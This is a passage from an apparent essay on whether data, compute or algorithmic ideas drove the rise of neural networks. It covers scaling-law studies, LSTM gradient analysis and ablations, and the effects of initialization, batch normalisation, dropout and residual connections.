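The 2001 study doesn't explain why neural networks rose. Its learners included a simple weighted vote among features and a method that compared new cases with stored ones. If more data helps every method, it doesn't explain why one overtook the others. Data can account for the rise only if neural networks gained more from it than their rivals did. That fits the ImageNet contest, where hand-designed features improved little with a million images. It fits text less well, because methods that simply count word sequences also improve with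 more text.

### How error falls with data

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained recent networks for four tasks on portions of the data that roughly doubled at each step, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each portion, they searched for the network size that did best on a fixed validation set. They removed weight decay and similar techniques so that the network's size would be the main limit on what it could fit. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

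The general form of the curve is:

error = a × D^(−b) + c

D is the amount of training data, a sets the overall level, and b determines how steeply the error falls. The constant c is a floor that more data can't lower, for example because some test labels are wrong or the network is too small. The first term is the reducible error. In statistical theory, b is usually 0.5 or 1. For example, halving the error in an estimate of how often a coin lands heads takes four times as many tosses, so b is 0.5. Hestness and colleagues mostly measured smaller values of b.

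| Task | Network | Measure | b | Data needed to halve it | Fall with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times | 67% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times | 51% |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 (LSTM) | Characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times | 50% |
| German–English translation | LSTM | Word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 220 times | 26% |
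| Predicting the next character | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times | 19% |
| Predicting the next word | LSTM | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 36,000 times | 14% |

The last two columns are calculated from b, with c set to zero. Hestness and colleagues fitted a floor only when they kept the size of a translation network fixed, which gave b values of 0.36 and 0.30. When they enlarged the network along with the data, the error kept falling for longer. Values of b from fits with and without a floor aren't comparable.

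Data looks nearly useless for language in this table, partly because of the measure. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so halving it is very hard. A language model with a perplexity of 60 has a cross-entropy of 4.09. Ten times the text would lower the cross-entropy by 14 percent to 3.52, which is a perplexity of 34.

The exponents can also be used to calculate how much more data would give the same improvement as a new method. Matching a method that lowers the error by 10 percent would take about 1.4 times as much data in speech, while matching one that lowers cross-entropy by 10 percent in word prediction would take about five times as much text. The same percentage improvement therefore saves more data where the curve is flatter.

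This exchange rate is the same at every scale only if new ideas leave b unchanged. Hestness and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had nearly the same b in word-level language modeling, though their errors differed. If that held generally, the credit for progress could be split consistently on a logarithmic scale. But the study compared designs from the same few years, and LSTMs and Transformers appear to have different exponents.

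The law also fails when data is scarce. With fewer than about 25 images per category, or 25,000 in all, the ResNets did no better than random guessing. Older datasets weren't necessarily below this threshold, since Caltech 101 had about 90 images per category and the 1989 digit set had over 700, although the threshold probably varies with the task and the network. Hestness and colleagues also found that networks with poor initial weights or training settings can do no better than guessing even with enough data. A researcher in 2000 whose deep network failed this way could not easily have told whether it needed more examples or better initial weights, both of which were on Hinton's list of problems.

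### A worked example from speech

The clearest example for recurrent networks is *Deep Speech 2*, which passes sound through convolutional layers and then through recurrent layers that read it in both directions. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained a network with 68 million weights on random subsets of nearly 12,000 hours of English speech, for up to 20 epochs each time. They measured word error, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

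| Hours of speech | Word error, ordinary recordings | Formula below | Word error, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 29.2% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 13.8% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 11.5% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 9.5% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 8.4% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues describe this as a power law in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about 40 percent. On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase actually cut it by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent, so the curve flattens. Adding a floor fits it well:

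word error = 23.6 × (hours / 120)^(−0.46) + 5.6

Halving the reducible part of the error takes 2^(1/0.46), or about 4.5, times as much speech. Going from 120 to 540 hours lowers the total error from 29.2 to 17.4 percent, a 40 percent reduction. At 12,000 hours, the total error is 8.4 percent, of which only 2.8 points are reducible. A 4.5-fold increase from there, to 54,000 hours, would lower the total only to 7.0 percent, a 17 percent reduction.

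The floor of 5.6 percent is uncertain because the formula fits three numbers to five measurements. It also applies only to this network and training method. A network with 100 million weights reached 7.73 percent on the same recordings. By the formula, the 68-million-weight network would have needed about 22,000 hours of speech to match that.

Baidu's earlier system, Deep Speech 1, had an error of 24.0 percent on an internal test set, and the new system lowered this to 13.6 percent, a drop of 43 percent. The earlier system used over 7,000 hours of speech, and going from 7,000 to 12,000 hours lowers the error by only about 9 percent on the curve above. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from other changes, including new training methods and larger networks that did nearly eight times as much computation per example.

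One of those methods was batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit using averages over the training batch. In networks with 38 million weights, it lowered the error from 10.83 to 9.52 percent with seven recurrent layers but raised it from 13.55 to 14.40 percent with one. Amodei and colleagues thought that a network with one recurrent layer couldn't make use of thousands of hours of speech, so they needed a deeper network to benefit from the data, and batch normalisation to train it well.

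In other cases, a new idea helped less at larger scale. Gated recurrent units use a simpler version of the LSTM's gates. In nine-layer networks with 38 million weights, they had an error of 8.19 percent, compared with 9.52 percent for plain recurrent units. At 100 million weights, plain units did slightly better, with an error of 7.73 percent against 7.78, though the plain network also had more layers.

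### Why more data also needs more compute

Most experiments meant to vary only the data also vary the compute, because more examples mean more training steps. A larger dataset also calls for a larger network, which does more arithmetic at each step.

Hestness and colleagues found that more data stops helping when the network is too small. A Deep Speech 2 network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million weights stopped at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million weights stayed close to the power law as the data grew much further. Anyone who tested only the smallest network would have wrongly concluded that speech recognition doesn't benefit from more than 170 hours of data.

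They also measured how fast the best network size grows. For ResNets, the number of weights rose in proportion to D^0.573, and for two-layer LSTMs that predict words, it rose in proportion to D^0.69. If arithmetic per example grows in step with the weights and the number of epochs stays the same, halving a ResNet's top-1 error takes:

- 9.4 times as many images
- 3.6 times as many weights
- 9.4 × 3.6 ≈ 34 times the compute

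For word prediction, ten times the text goes with 4.9 times as many weights and 49 times the compute, and cross-entropy falls by only 14 percent. Extra data is therefore of little use to a group without the extra compute. The Baidu group's own largest networks ran out of GPU memory, and its longest runs took six weeks. Errors on the largest portions of data tended to lie above the power law, and better tuning closed much of the gap. The exponents therefore describe what well-tuned networks can achieve, and a group that left its settings unchanged would have gained less from more data.

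### CNNs on hundreds of millions of photographs

Sun and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, open their study by claiming "unanimous agreement" that large labelled datasets and computing power produced the success of CNNs. But they also note that over five years GPUs had become faster and networks larger, while the largest common image dataset had stayed at about a million images. Their claim about data can therefore be true only of the start of the rise.

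"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) tested the effect of more data using JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labelled the images using web signals and user feedback, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M for four epochs, which took 50 GPUs about two months, and then trained it further on ImageNet. The first stage is called pre-training and the second fine-tuning. Unlike the older kind of pre-training, this kind uses labels.

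Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. Using more than 200 times as many images removed only 8 percent of the errors, whereas the Baidu group's power law would have implied a fivefold reduction. But that law applied to adding pictures of the same thousand categories, while most of the JFT images showed other things and many had wrong labels. The network also stayed the same size. Sun and colleagues considered their results an underestimate because they based their training settings on experience with a million images and lacked the compute to search for better ones, or even to train for the planned ten epochs.

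The gains were larger in object detection. On the PASCAL VOC test, mean average precision rose from 76.3 to 81.4. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. On COCO, another detection test, the extra images added 3 points for a 152-layer network but only 1.87 for a 50-layer one. An earlier group had trained AlexNet and VGG networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that detection stopped improving with more images. Sun and colleagues suspected that those networks had been too small.

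Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, went ten times further at Facebook, with up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. Their networks, which were variants of ResNet called ResNeXt, learned to predict the hashtags that users had attached. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They trained three large networks on 940 million photographs whose hashtags matched ImageNet's categories:

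| Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet only | Top-1 accuracy, Instagram first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 million | 36 billion | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| 466 million | 87 billion | No meaningful gain | 85.1% |
| 829 million | 153 billion | No meaningful gain | 85.4% |

When trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the two larger networks did no better than the smallest, although the largest did more than four times as much arithmetic. After training on Instagram images, going from the smallest network to the largest added 1.2 points. Extra compute helped only when there was also extra data, and it made the extra data more useful, so here too the credit each gets depends on which is counted first.

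Training the smallest of these networks on 3.5 billion images took 336 GPUs about 22 days. If training ran for two epochs, the group's example for that dataset, it used about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the standard formula, more than 3,000 times AlexNet's total.

The study's results also depended on ideas about how to sample and label the images. Some hashtags are far more common than others, and evening out how often each appeared in training raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points over sampling them in proportion to their popularity. That is more than the 4.6 points that the Instagram images added for the 193-million-weight network, although the sampling test used a smaller network. Matching the hashtags to ImageNet's categories also worked better than using twice as many images without matching them. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing suitable labels may be at least as important as collecting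 more images.

Gains slowed between one billion and 3.5 billion images. Some of ImageNet's remaining error is also a floor of the kind c describes. When five people checked the answers marked wrong and accepted those that at least four judged correct, accuracy rose to 87.5 percent for a network trained on ImageNet alone and to 90.4 percent for the one trained on 3.5 billion images. By this measure, the benefit of scale was 2.9 points, which is smaller than the gap between their raw scores.

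In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested the belief, common among researchers, that CNNs could not compete with vision Transformers at the largest scales. They pre-trained NFNets, a family of CNNs from 2021, in different sizes on about 4 billion labelled images, for between a quarter of an epoch and eight epochs. The compute ranged from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

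The loss on unseen images fell along a straight line as compute increased, with both plotted on logarithmic scales. The best network size and the best number of epochs both grew with the compute budget, at about the same rate. After fine-tuning, the largest network reached 90.4 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 86.8 percent for the best NFNet without extra data. Two vision Transformers that would have needed about 120,000 and 280,000 core-hours had reached 90.2 and 90.45 percent, respectively.

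The match with Transformers is approximate. Smith and colleagues estimated the Transformers' compute by eye from typical training speeds, and their own NFNets had been optimised for the chips used in the comparison. The Transformers had also trained on a smaller version of the image collection. But the result shows that CNNs kept improving up to a scale thousands of times larger than ImageNet.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", Sutton's argument for methods that exploit computation. They limit this to "sensibly designed" models, meaning models that are sufficiently expressive and have stable gradients. Much of what algorithmic ideas have achieved since 1989 was to make networks meet this condition. For much of the period before 2010, researchers didn't know how to build deep networks with stable gradients. NFNets also relied on a newer method of limiting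 large gradients during training.

Among modern networks, a better design still cut the compute needed to reach about 89 percent accuracy by roughly half. In *CoAtNet* (2021), a network that combines convolution with the Transformer's attention used half the training time and half the weights of the best NFNet trained on JFT-300M, and almost matched its 89.2 percent accuracy. A larger version, with about the same training compute as the NFNet, reached 89.77 percent.

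### Larger LSTMs on a fixed text

Language modelling isolates the effect of compute more cleanly, because researchers can enlarge a network while keeping the text the same. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) did this at Google in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. They used the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has a vocabulary of 793,471 words and about 0.8 billion words of training text, about a thousand times more than the Penn Treebank.

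Recurrent networks didn't have a clear lead on this benchmark before then. A model that counts sequences of up to five words had a perplexity of 67.6, and a plain recurrent network had 68.3. The best earlier single model combined a recurrent network with count-based features and had a perplexity of 51.3. Jozefowicz and colleagues then trained LSTMs of increasing size.

| Network | Test perplexity |
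|---|---|
| LSTM, 512 units | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 1,024 units | 48.2 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, without dropout | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, with dropout | 32.2 |
| Two LSTM layers of 8,192 units | 30.6 |
| The same, with words read letter by letter | 30.0 |

The best networks were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory. On 32 GPUs, the 2,048-unit network beat the earlier record within two hours. Later gains took far longer, and the best network needed five days to reach a perplexity of 35 and ten days to reach 32.5. The best results came after three weeks.

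The drop in perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 lowers the cross-entropy by 14 percent, about as much as training on nine times as much text would, according to the Baidu group's exponent for LSTMs. This estimate is rough because the Baidu group used a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, but it shows how much bigger networks and better methods could still improve results on a fixed text. Count-based models were the first to benefit from having a billion words, and recurrent networks overtook them only when researchers trained larger LSTMs well.

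The networks differed in more than size. Dropout lowered perplexity by 5.7 points at the same size, and a plain recurrent network was about 5 points worse than an LSTM of comparable size. Training at this scale also depended on an algorithm. For each word it predicts, an ordinary network scores every word in the vocabulary, which would have been too slow with nearly 800,000 words. Jozefowicz and colleagues instead scored the correct words against a random sample of 8,192 others and corrected for the sampling, which cut the arithmetic in that step about a hundredfold. Without such a shortcut, the same GPUs could not have trained networks of this size in three weeks.

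### From the curves to the history

These studies show that more data and compute improve a fixed method predictably, with diminishing returns. The best evidence that the methods were waiting for data and compute comes from speech recognition. Deep Speech 2 got 29 percent of words wrong when trained on 120 hours of speech and 8.5 percent wrong when trained on 12,000. The Wall Street Journal recordings, a standard collection from the early 1990s, contain only about 80 hours, so a network that learns to transcribe speech directly from sound would have looked unpromising on them, even with the methods of 2015. The comparison is somewhat unfair to small datasets, because Amodei and colleagues built the network for thousands of hours, and a smaller one might have done better on 120.

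But the curves start from methods that already work at scale. The ResNets had shortcut connections from 2015, and the best LSTMs used dropout from 2012, so these experiments don't show what scale would have done for the training methods of 1989 or 1997. To test whether scale alone explains the history, someone would have to train the original designs with their original methods on modern amounts of data and compute.

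The nearest evidence is Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit network, where the gain from extra images under the old training method implies a b of about 0.2. If the power law held, the old method would need more than 90 times as many images, nearly 700,000, to match what modern training methods achieved with the original 7,291. This estimate is very rough because it relies on only two points on the curve, each based on a few dozen errors. It is probably also too low, because a network with fewer than 10,000 weights would likely stop improving long before it had that many images.

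## Experiments that take an idea away

Ablations can test whether extra compute or data would help a method that lacks an essential part, a question scaling experiments leave open. The most useful results here are cases where extra layers, training steps or examples didn't help until somebody changed the method. The oldest concerns recurrent networks.

### Why a plain recurrent network forgets

Consider a recurrent network with a single unit, whose state at step t is:

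x(t) = w × σ(x(t−1)) + input(t) + b

Here w is the recurrent weight, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A small change in x(t−1) changes x(t) by w × σ′(x(t−1)) times as much, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. To learn that something at an early step k affected the result at a later step t, gradient descent needs the effect of x(k) on x(t). By the chain rule, this is a product with one factor per step:

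effect of x(k) on x(t) = w σ′(x(t−1)) × w σ′(x(t−2)) × … × w σ′(x(k))

The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.25. With w = 1, each factor is at most 0.25, so over ten steps the product is at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth. With a larger weight, the product can explode. If w is 5 and the unit stays where the sigmoid is steepest, each factor is 1.25, and the product reaches about 5 billion after a hundred steps.

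Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an analysis in 1994. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the 1994 argument from one unit to many, where w becomes a matrix. The gradient must vanish if the matrix stretches every state by a factor of less than 4 for sigmoid units, or less than 1 for tanh units, whose slope can reach 1.

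Longer training doesn't solve this problem. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, point out that the part of the gradient from distant steps is tiny, but the gradient as a whole isn't, because the part from recent steps is large. A learning rate a million times higher would make up for the shrinkage, but it would also scale up the recent part and ruin the training. Plain recurrent networks therefore learn short-range patterns easily but hardly learn long-range ones at all.

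In the article that introduced the LSTM, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) wrote that existing methods for training networks to remember inputs over long gaps "take too much time or do not work well at all". They saw no clear practical advantage in these methods over ordinary networks that look at a limited window of recent inputs.

### How the LSTM preserves the gradient

The LSTM adds a second state, the cell c, which changes by addition. At each step, the network combines the new input x(t) with its previous output y(t−1):

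- New content: z(t) = tanh(Wz x(t) + Rz y(t−1) + bz)
- Input gate: i(t) = σ(Wi x(t) + Ri y(t−1) + bi)
- Forget gate: f(t) = σ(Wf x(t) + Rf y(t−1) + bf)
- Output gate: o(t) = σ(Wo x(t) + Ro y(t−1) + bo)
- Cell: c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × z(t)
- Output: y(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Each W and R is a matrix of learned weights, and each b is a list of learned constants. The gates take values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the cell to pass on. The standard version in *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) also has "peephole" connections, which feed the cell's value into the gates.

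In an LSTM, the gradient along the direct path from cell state c(t) back to c(t−1) is multiplied only by the forget gate's value, f(t), and not by a recurrent weight or sigmoid slope. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to setting f to 1 at every step, so the gradient along this path stayed the same size even over a thousand steps. Gradients also flow through the gates and the output, where they can still shrink or explode, but the direct path is enough to carry information about distant steps.

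The forget gate weakens this guarantee. If a network starts with small random weights, its forget gates start near 0.5, which leaves about 0.001 after ten steps (0.5¹⁰). Starting the constant bf at 1 raises f to about 0.73 and leaves 0.04 after ten steps, and starting it at 2 leaves 0.28. The paper that introduced the forget gate in 2000 recommended a high starting value, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found in 2015 that many practitioners didn't know about it. They warn that anyone who doesn't use a high starting value could wrongly conclude that LSTMs can't learn long-range patterns.

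In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to solve artificial tasks with long time gaps that no earlier recurrent method had solved. A Willamette University course page titled *Long Short-Term Memory* gives figures for one such task, the embedded Reber grammar, in which a symbol near the end of a string has to match one near the start. A plain recurrent network doesn't learn it. An older and more laborious training method sometimes succeeds after about 100,000 sequences, while the LSTM always succeeds, usually after about 10,000. On this task, the better design reduced the number of training examples needed by roughly nine tenths.

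The LSTM does not cure exploding gradients, but there is a simple remedy, gradient clipping. Before each update, the program measures the length of the gradient g. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the program shortens it:

g ← g × τ / length of g

Pascanu and colleagues explain why clipping works by picturing the loss as a landscape with a steep wall. An ordinary step at the wall throws the weights far away, but clipping shortens the step, so the weights stay nearby and training can continue. According to the review *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016), Tomas Mikolov proposed clipping in 2012, and it made it possible to train recurrent networks on large datasets with simple methods. On the Penn Treebank, clipping lowered both training and test error, so it helps the network learn rather than preventing overfitting.

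Vanishing gradients have no equally simple fix. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explain that a near-zero gradient can mean either that the network's weights are badly set or that the distant input doesn't matter, and that the gradient alone isn't enough to determine which.

Gradient clipping takes almost no arithmetic, so a lack of compute can't have directly stopped researchers from using it in the 1990s. But faster machines and larger text datasets may have made exploding gradients harder to ignore.

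### Which parts of the LSTM mattered

The LSTM has many parts, and two large studies in 2015 tested whether it needs them all. Greff and colleagues compared the standard design with eight variants, each with one part changed, on three tasks: labelling the speech sounds in TIMIT, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in 382 chorales by Bach. They searched for good settings for each of the nine designs, with 200 random trials per task. The 5,400 runs took nearly 15 years of processor time. The table gives the results for the best tenth of the runs.

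| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No tanh on the cell's output | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No input gate | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| No output gate | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| No tanh on the new content | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| One gate for both input and forgetting | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
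| No peepholes | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gates also read the previous gates | No significant change | No significant change | Worse |

None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. The last variant, which adds nine weight matrices, restores a feature of the 1997 design that later papers had dropped. Learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results, far more than network size, the next most important setting. Larger networks did better, but with diminishing returns.

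Jozefowicz and colleagues used an automated search to look for better designs. They started with the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), changed them at random and kept the best. The search covered 10,000 designs and 230,000 combinations of design and settings. The group also removed the LSTM's gates one at a time. One test task was arithmetic, in which the network reads two numbers of up to eight digits, mixed with meaningless characters, and writes their sum or difference. In another, the network predicts the next character of nested XML tags.

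| Network | Arithmetic, accuracy | XML, accuracy | Penn Treebank perplexity, 5 million weights | Penn Treebank perplexity, 20 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tanh network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 123 | 98 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 110 | 81 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 120 | 100 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% | 116 | 85 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 111 | 82 |
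| LSTM, forget gate starting high | 90.2% | 44.4% | 110 | 80 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 108 | 92 |
| Best new design on arithmetic and XML | 92.1% | 47.5% | 110 | 95 |

(The perplexities are calculated from the log-likelihoods in the study, which disagree with two of its printed perplexities.)

On the arithmetic task, a larger network couldn't make up for a missing forget gate. Removing the gate brought the LSTM down to the level of a plain network, and the group saw only slight gains from using 1 million weights instead of 250,000. The LSTM without the gate resembles the 1997 original, though some details and the training method differ. If the original also fails at this task, then the LSTM lacked an essential part until 2000, and faster computers alone would not have been enough.

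Greff and colleagues found that removing the output gate hurt speech and handwriting recognition, while Jozefowicz and colleagues rated it the least important gate. The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. Speech and pen movements are continuous signals, and Greff and colleagues suspected that the input and output gates matter more for such signals than for sequences of symbols.

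The search found no design that beat both the LSTM and the GRU in all conditions. On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM was clearly best once the networks were large and used dropout. This gives the waiting claim limited support, because thousands of trials struggled to improve on the LSTM design from 2000. But the search only made small changes to the LSTM and the GRU, and its three best designs all resembled the GRU, so it shows little about very different architectures.

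*The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) simplified the LSTM further, to a unit with a single gate that performs about as well as the GRU with two thirds as many weights. Le, Jaitly and Hinton, in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015), used plain recurrent networks with ReLU and no gates, and initialized the recurrent matrix to copy the state unchanged. Each step's factor then starts at 1 for active units, much as in the LSTM's cell, and they report results comparable to the LSTM's. So gates weren't strictly necessary, but every successful design had some way to keep the product of factors from shrinking.

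### Pre-training, starting weights and rectified units

Feed-forward networks, including CNNs, have the same problem across layers instead of time steps. As the gradient passes back, each layer multiplies it by weights and activation slopes. Fleuret notes in *Parameter initialization* that the gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if the weights are badly chosen or the units are on the flat parts of their activation functions.

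Unsupervised pre-training, which Hinton's group revived in 2006, was the first widely used remedy for the difficulty of training deep networks. It set reasonable weights one layer at a time before backpropagation adjusted the whole network on labelled examples. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote that nobody seemed to have trained deep fully connected networks successfully before 2006, and that every success since had used new ways of setting the starting weights or of training. They also cited recent work in which pre-training still helped with very large training sets. On that evidence, more labelled data alone would not have made pre-training unnecessary.

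Glorot and Bengio investigated why backpropagation from random weights did so badly, and found the logistic sigmoid unsuited to it. They also proposed a better scale for the random weights. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with variance s, its output has n × s times the variance of one input. With 1,000 inputs and s = 0.0001, the variance falls tenfold in each layer and 100,000-fold in five. Setting s to 1/n keeps the variance constant in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the sum runs over the layer's m outputs, so keeping the variance constant requires 1/m. They compromised on 2/(n + m).

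This rule adds no compute. On 100,000 pictures of simple shapes, a five-layer tanh network that started this way had a test error of 50.5 percent, against 59.5 percent for a tuned support vector machine. This doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because it compares two different methods.

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported that networks with ReLU reach their best performance without pre-training when there are plenty of labelled examples. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for any positive input, so active units don't shrink the gradient as sigmoids do. The networks could still benefit from extra unlabelled examples, so pre-training kept some value where labels were scarce, which matches Hinton's later assessment.

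Several things therefore replaced pre-training within about two years. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues replaced it with days of GPU time and a constant supply of deformed digits, while keeping the old tanh function. Glorot and colleagues showed that changing the non-linearity also made it unnecessary, given enough labels. In 2012, AlexNet combined all of these and won ImageNet without layer-by-layer pre-training. Between 2006 and 2010, pre-training had made up for labels, compute and better non-linearities that most groups didn't yet have or use. It probably kept interest in deep networks going during those years, so its absence from today's CNNs doesn't mean it was worthless.

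### Batch normalisation and dropout

Even with good starting weights, a layer's inputs drift during training because the weights below it keep changing. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling each unit's input x with the mean and variance over the current batch:

x̂ = (x − mean) / √variance
output = γ × x̂ + β

The network learns γ and β, so it can undo the rescaling if that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on a variant of GoogLeNet with 13.6 million weights, using the same ImageNet photographs throughout. They counted how many training steps each version took to reach 72.2 percent top-1 accuracy, the best the original achieved.

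| Version | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| The same, with a 5 times higher learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a 30 times higher learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| Batch normalisation with sigmoid units, 5 times higher learning rate and other changes | Never | 69.8% |
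| Sigmoid units without batch normalisation | Never | 0.1% |

The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps compares the first and third rows. Batch normalisation alone gave a factor of 2.3, and the other changes supplied the rest. Some of these, such as a higher learning rate, depended on batch normalisation. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate fivefold without it, the weights grew until they overflowed. Other changes had little to do with batch normalisation, such as shuffling the images more thoroughly, which alone added about 1 percent to accuracy. The method itself is therefore equivalent to somewhere between 2.3 and 14 times the compute. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a 14-fold improvement takes more than seven years.

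The original network's accuracy peaked at 72.2 percent, while the fourth version, which used batch normalization, reached 74.8 percent in a fifth as many steps. More steps would not have closed this gap. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to steadier inputs to each layer, but said the method's exact effect on gradients needed further study. Newer networks can do without batch normalization, including the "normaliser-free" NFNets, which kept pace with vision Transformers.

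The last two rows show how much an ablation's result depends on the rest of the network. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid lowered accuracy to chance in the network without batch normalisation, but by only about three points in the network with it. ReLU was therefore indispensable until batch normalisation, a later invention, was added, and a modest improvement after that.

Dropout's value changed in the same way. The AlexNet team found it essential against overfitting, and the original version of Ioffe and Szegedy's network switched off 40 percent of the affected units in training. Batch normalisation let them remove dropout without more overfitting, and training became faster. Dropout remained important for recurrent networks. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that it didn't help language models with 5 million weights, but their best model with 20 million weights and dropout reached a perplexity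 of 80 on the Penn Treebank, compared with about 108 for most of their models without it. Without dropout, the larger models would probably have used most of their extra weights to memorise a text of only a million words.

### When more layers made the network worse

Residual connections are the clearest case of a change in method that stopped extra compute from doing harm. Batch normalisation and good starting weights let researchers train networks with dozens of layers, but the deeper ones often did worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) explain that this was surprising because a deeper network could match a shallower one's error by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input on unchanged. So a good solution exists, but gradient descent fails to find it.

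Their remedy was to add a shortcut around every two or three layers. If F(x) is what those layers compute from their input x, the block's output is:

y = F(x) + x

The layers only need to bring F close to zero to pass the input on unchanged. The equation resembles the LSTM's cell update, with layers in place of time steps. Where the input and output have the same size, the shortcut needs no weights and only a few additions. He and colleagues could therefore compare networks with and without the shortcut that had the same depth, number of weights and data, and practically the same compute.

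| Layers | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 error, plain | Top-1 error, with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Doubling the compute of the plain network by adding layers raised its error by 0.6 points, but with shortcuts, the same increase lowered error by nearly 3 points. The deeper plain network had higher training error throughout training, so overfitting can't explain the result. He and colleagues also trained for three times as many steps, and the problem remained.

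They doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because batch normalisation kept the signals and gradients in their plain networks at healthy sizes. They conjectured instead that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), which calls residual networks a standard building block of modern deep learning, still gives the gradient explanation. The experiments leave little doubt that shortcuts help, but they don't settle why.

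The shortcuts also let researchers get more accuracy from a given amount of arithmetic. A 152-layer ResNet does 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, about 40 percent fewer than the 19-layer VGG. Its top-5 error as a single network was 4.49 percent, compared with VGG's 7.1 percent.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found the same pattern in simplified networks. Averaged over ten random starts, going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse without shortcuts and still 1.5 times worse with them.

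Even with their shortcut connections, residual networks did not keep improving with depth. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, He and colleagues lowered the error from 8.75 percent with 20 layers to 6.43 percent with 110, while a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60 percent. But a 1,202-layer residual network, with more than ten times as many weights as the 110-layer one, had an error of 7.93 percent. Its training error was below 0.1 percent, so optimisation was no longer the obstacle. He and colleagues blamed overfitting to the small dataset and expected stronger regularisation to help.

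Hernandez and Brown list batch normalisation and residual connections among the causes of the 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet. In their breakdown, EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network by 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per epoch. Most of its saving therefore came from learning faster, and both ideas speed up learning. Part of the drop in epochs came from smoother learning-rate schedules, which often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

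### Did scale create the need for the ideas?

A defender of the scale claim can accept all of this but argue that these ideas matter only in large networks. On this view, growing compute created the problems, researchers fixed them as they came up, and compute was still the main cause of the networks' rise.

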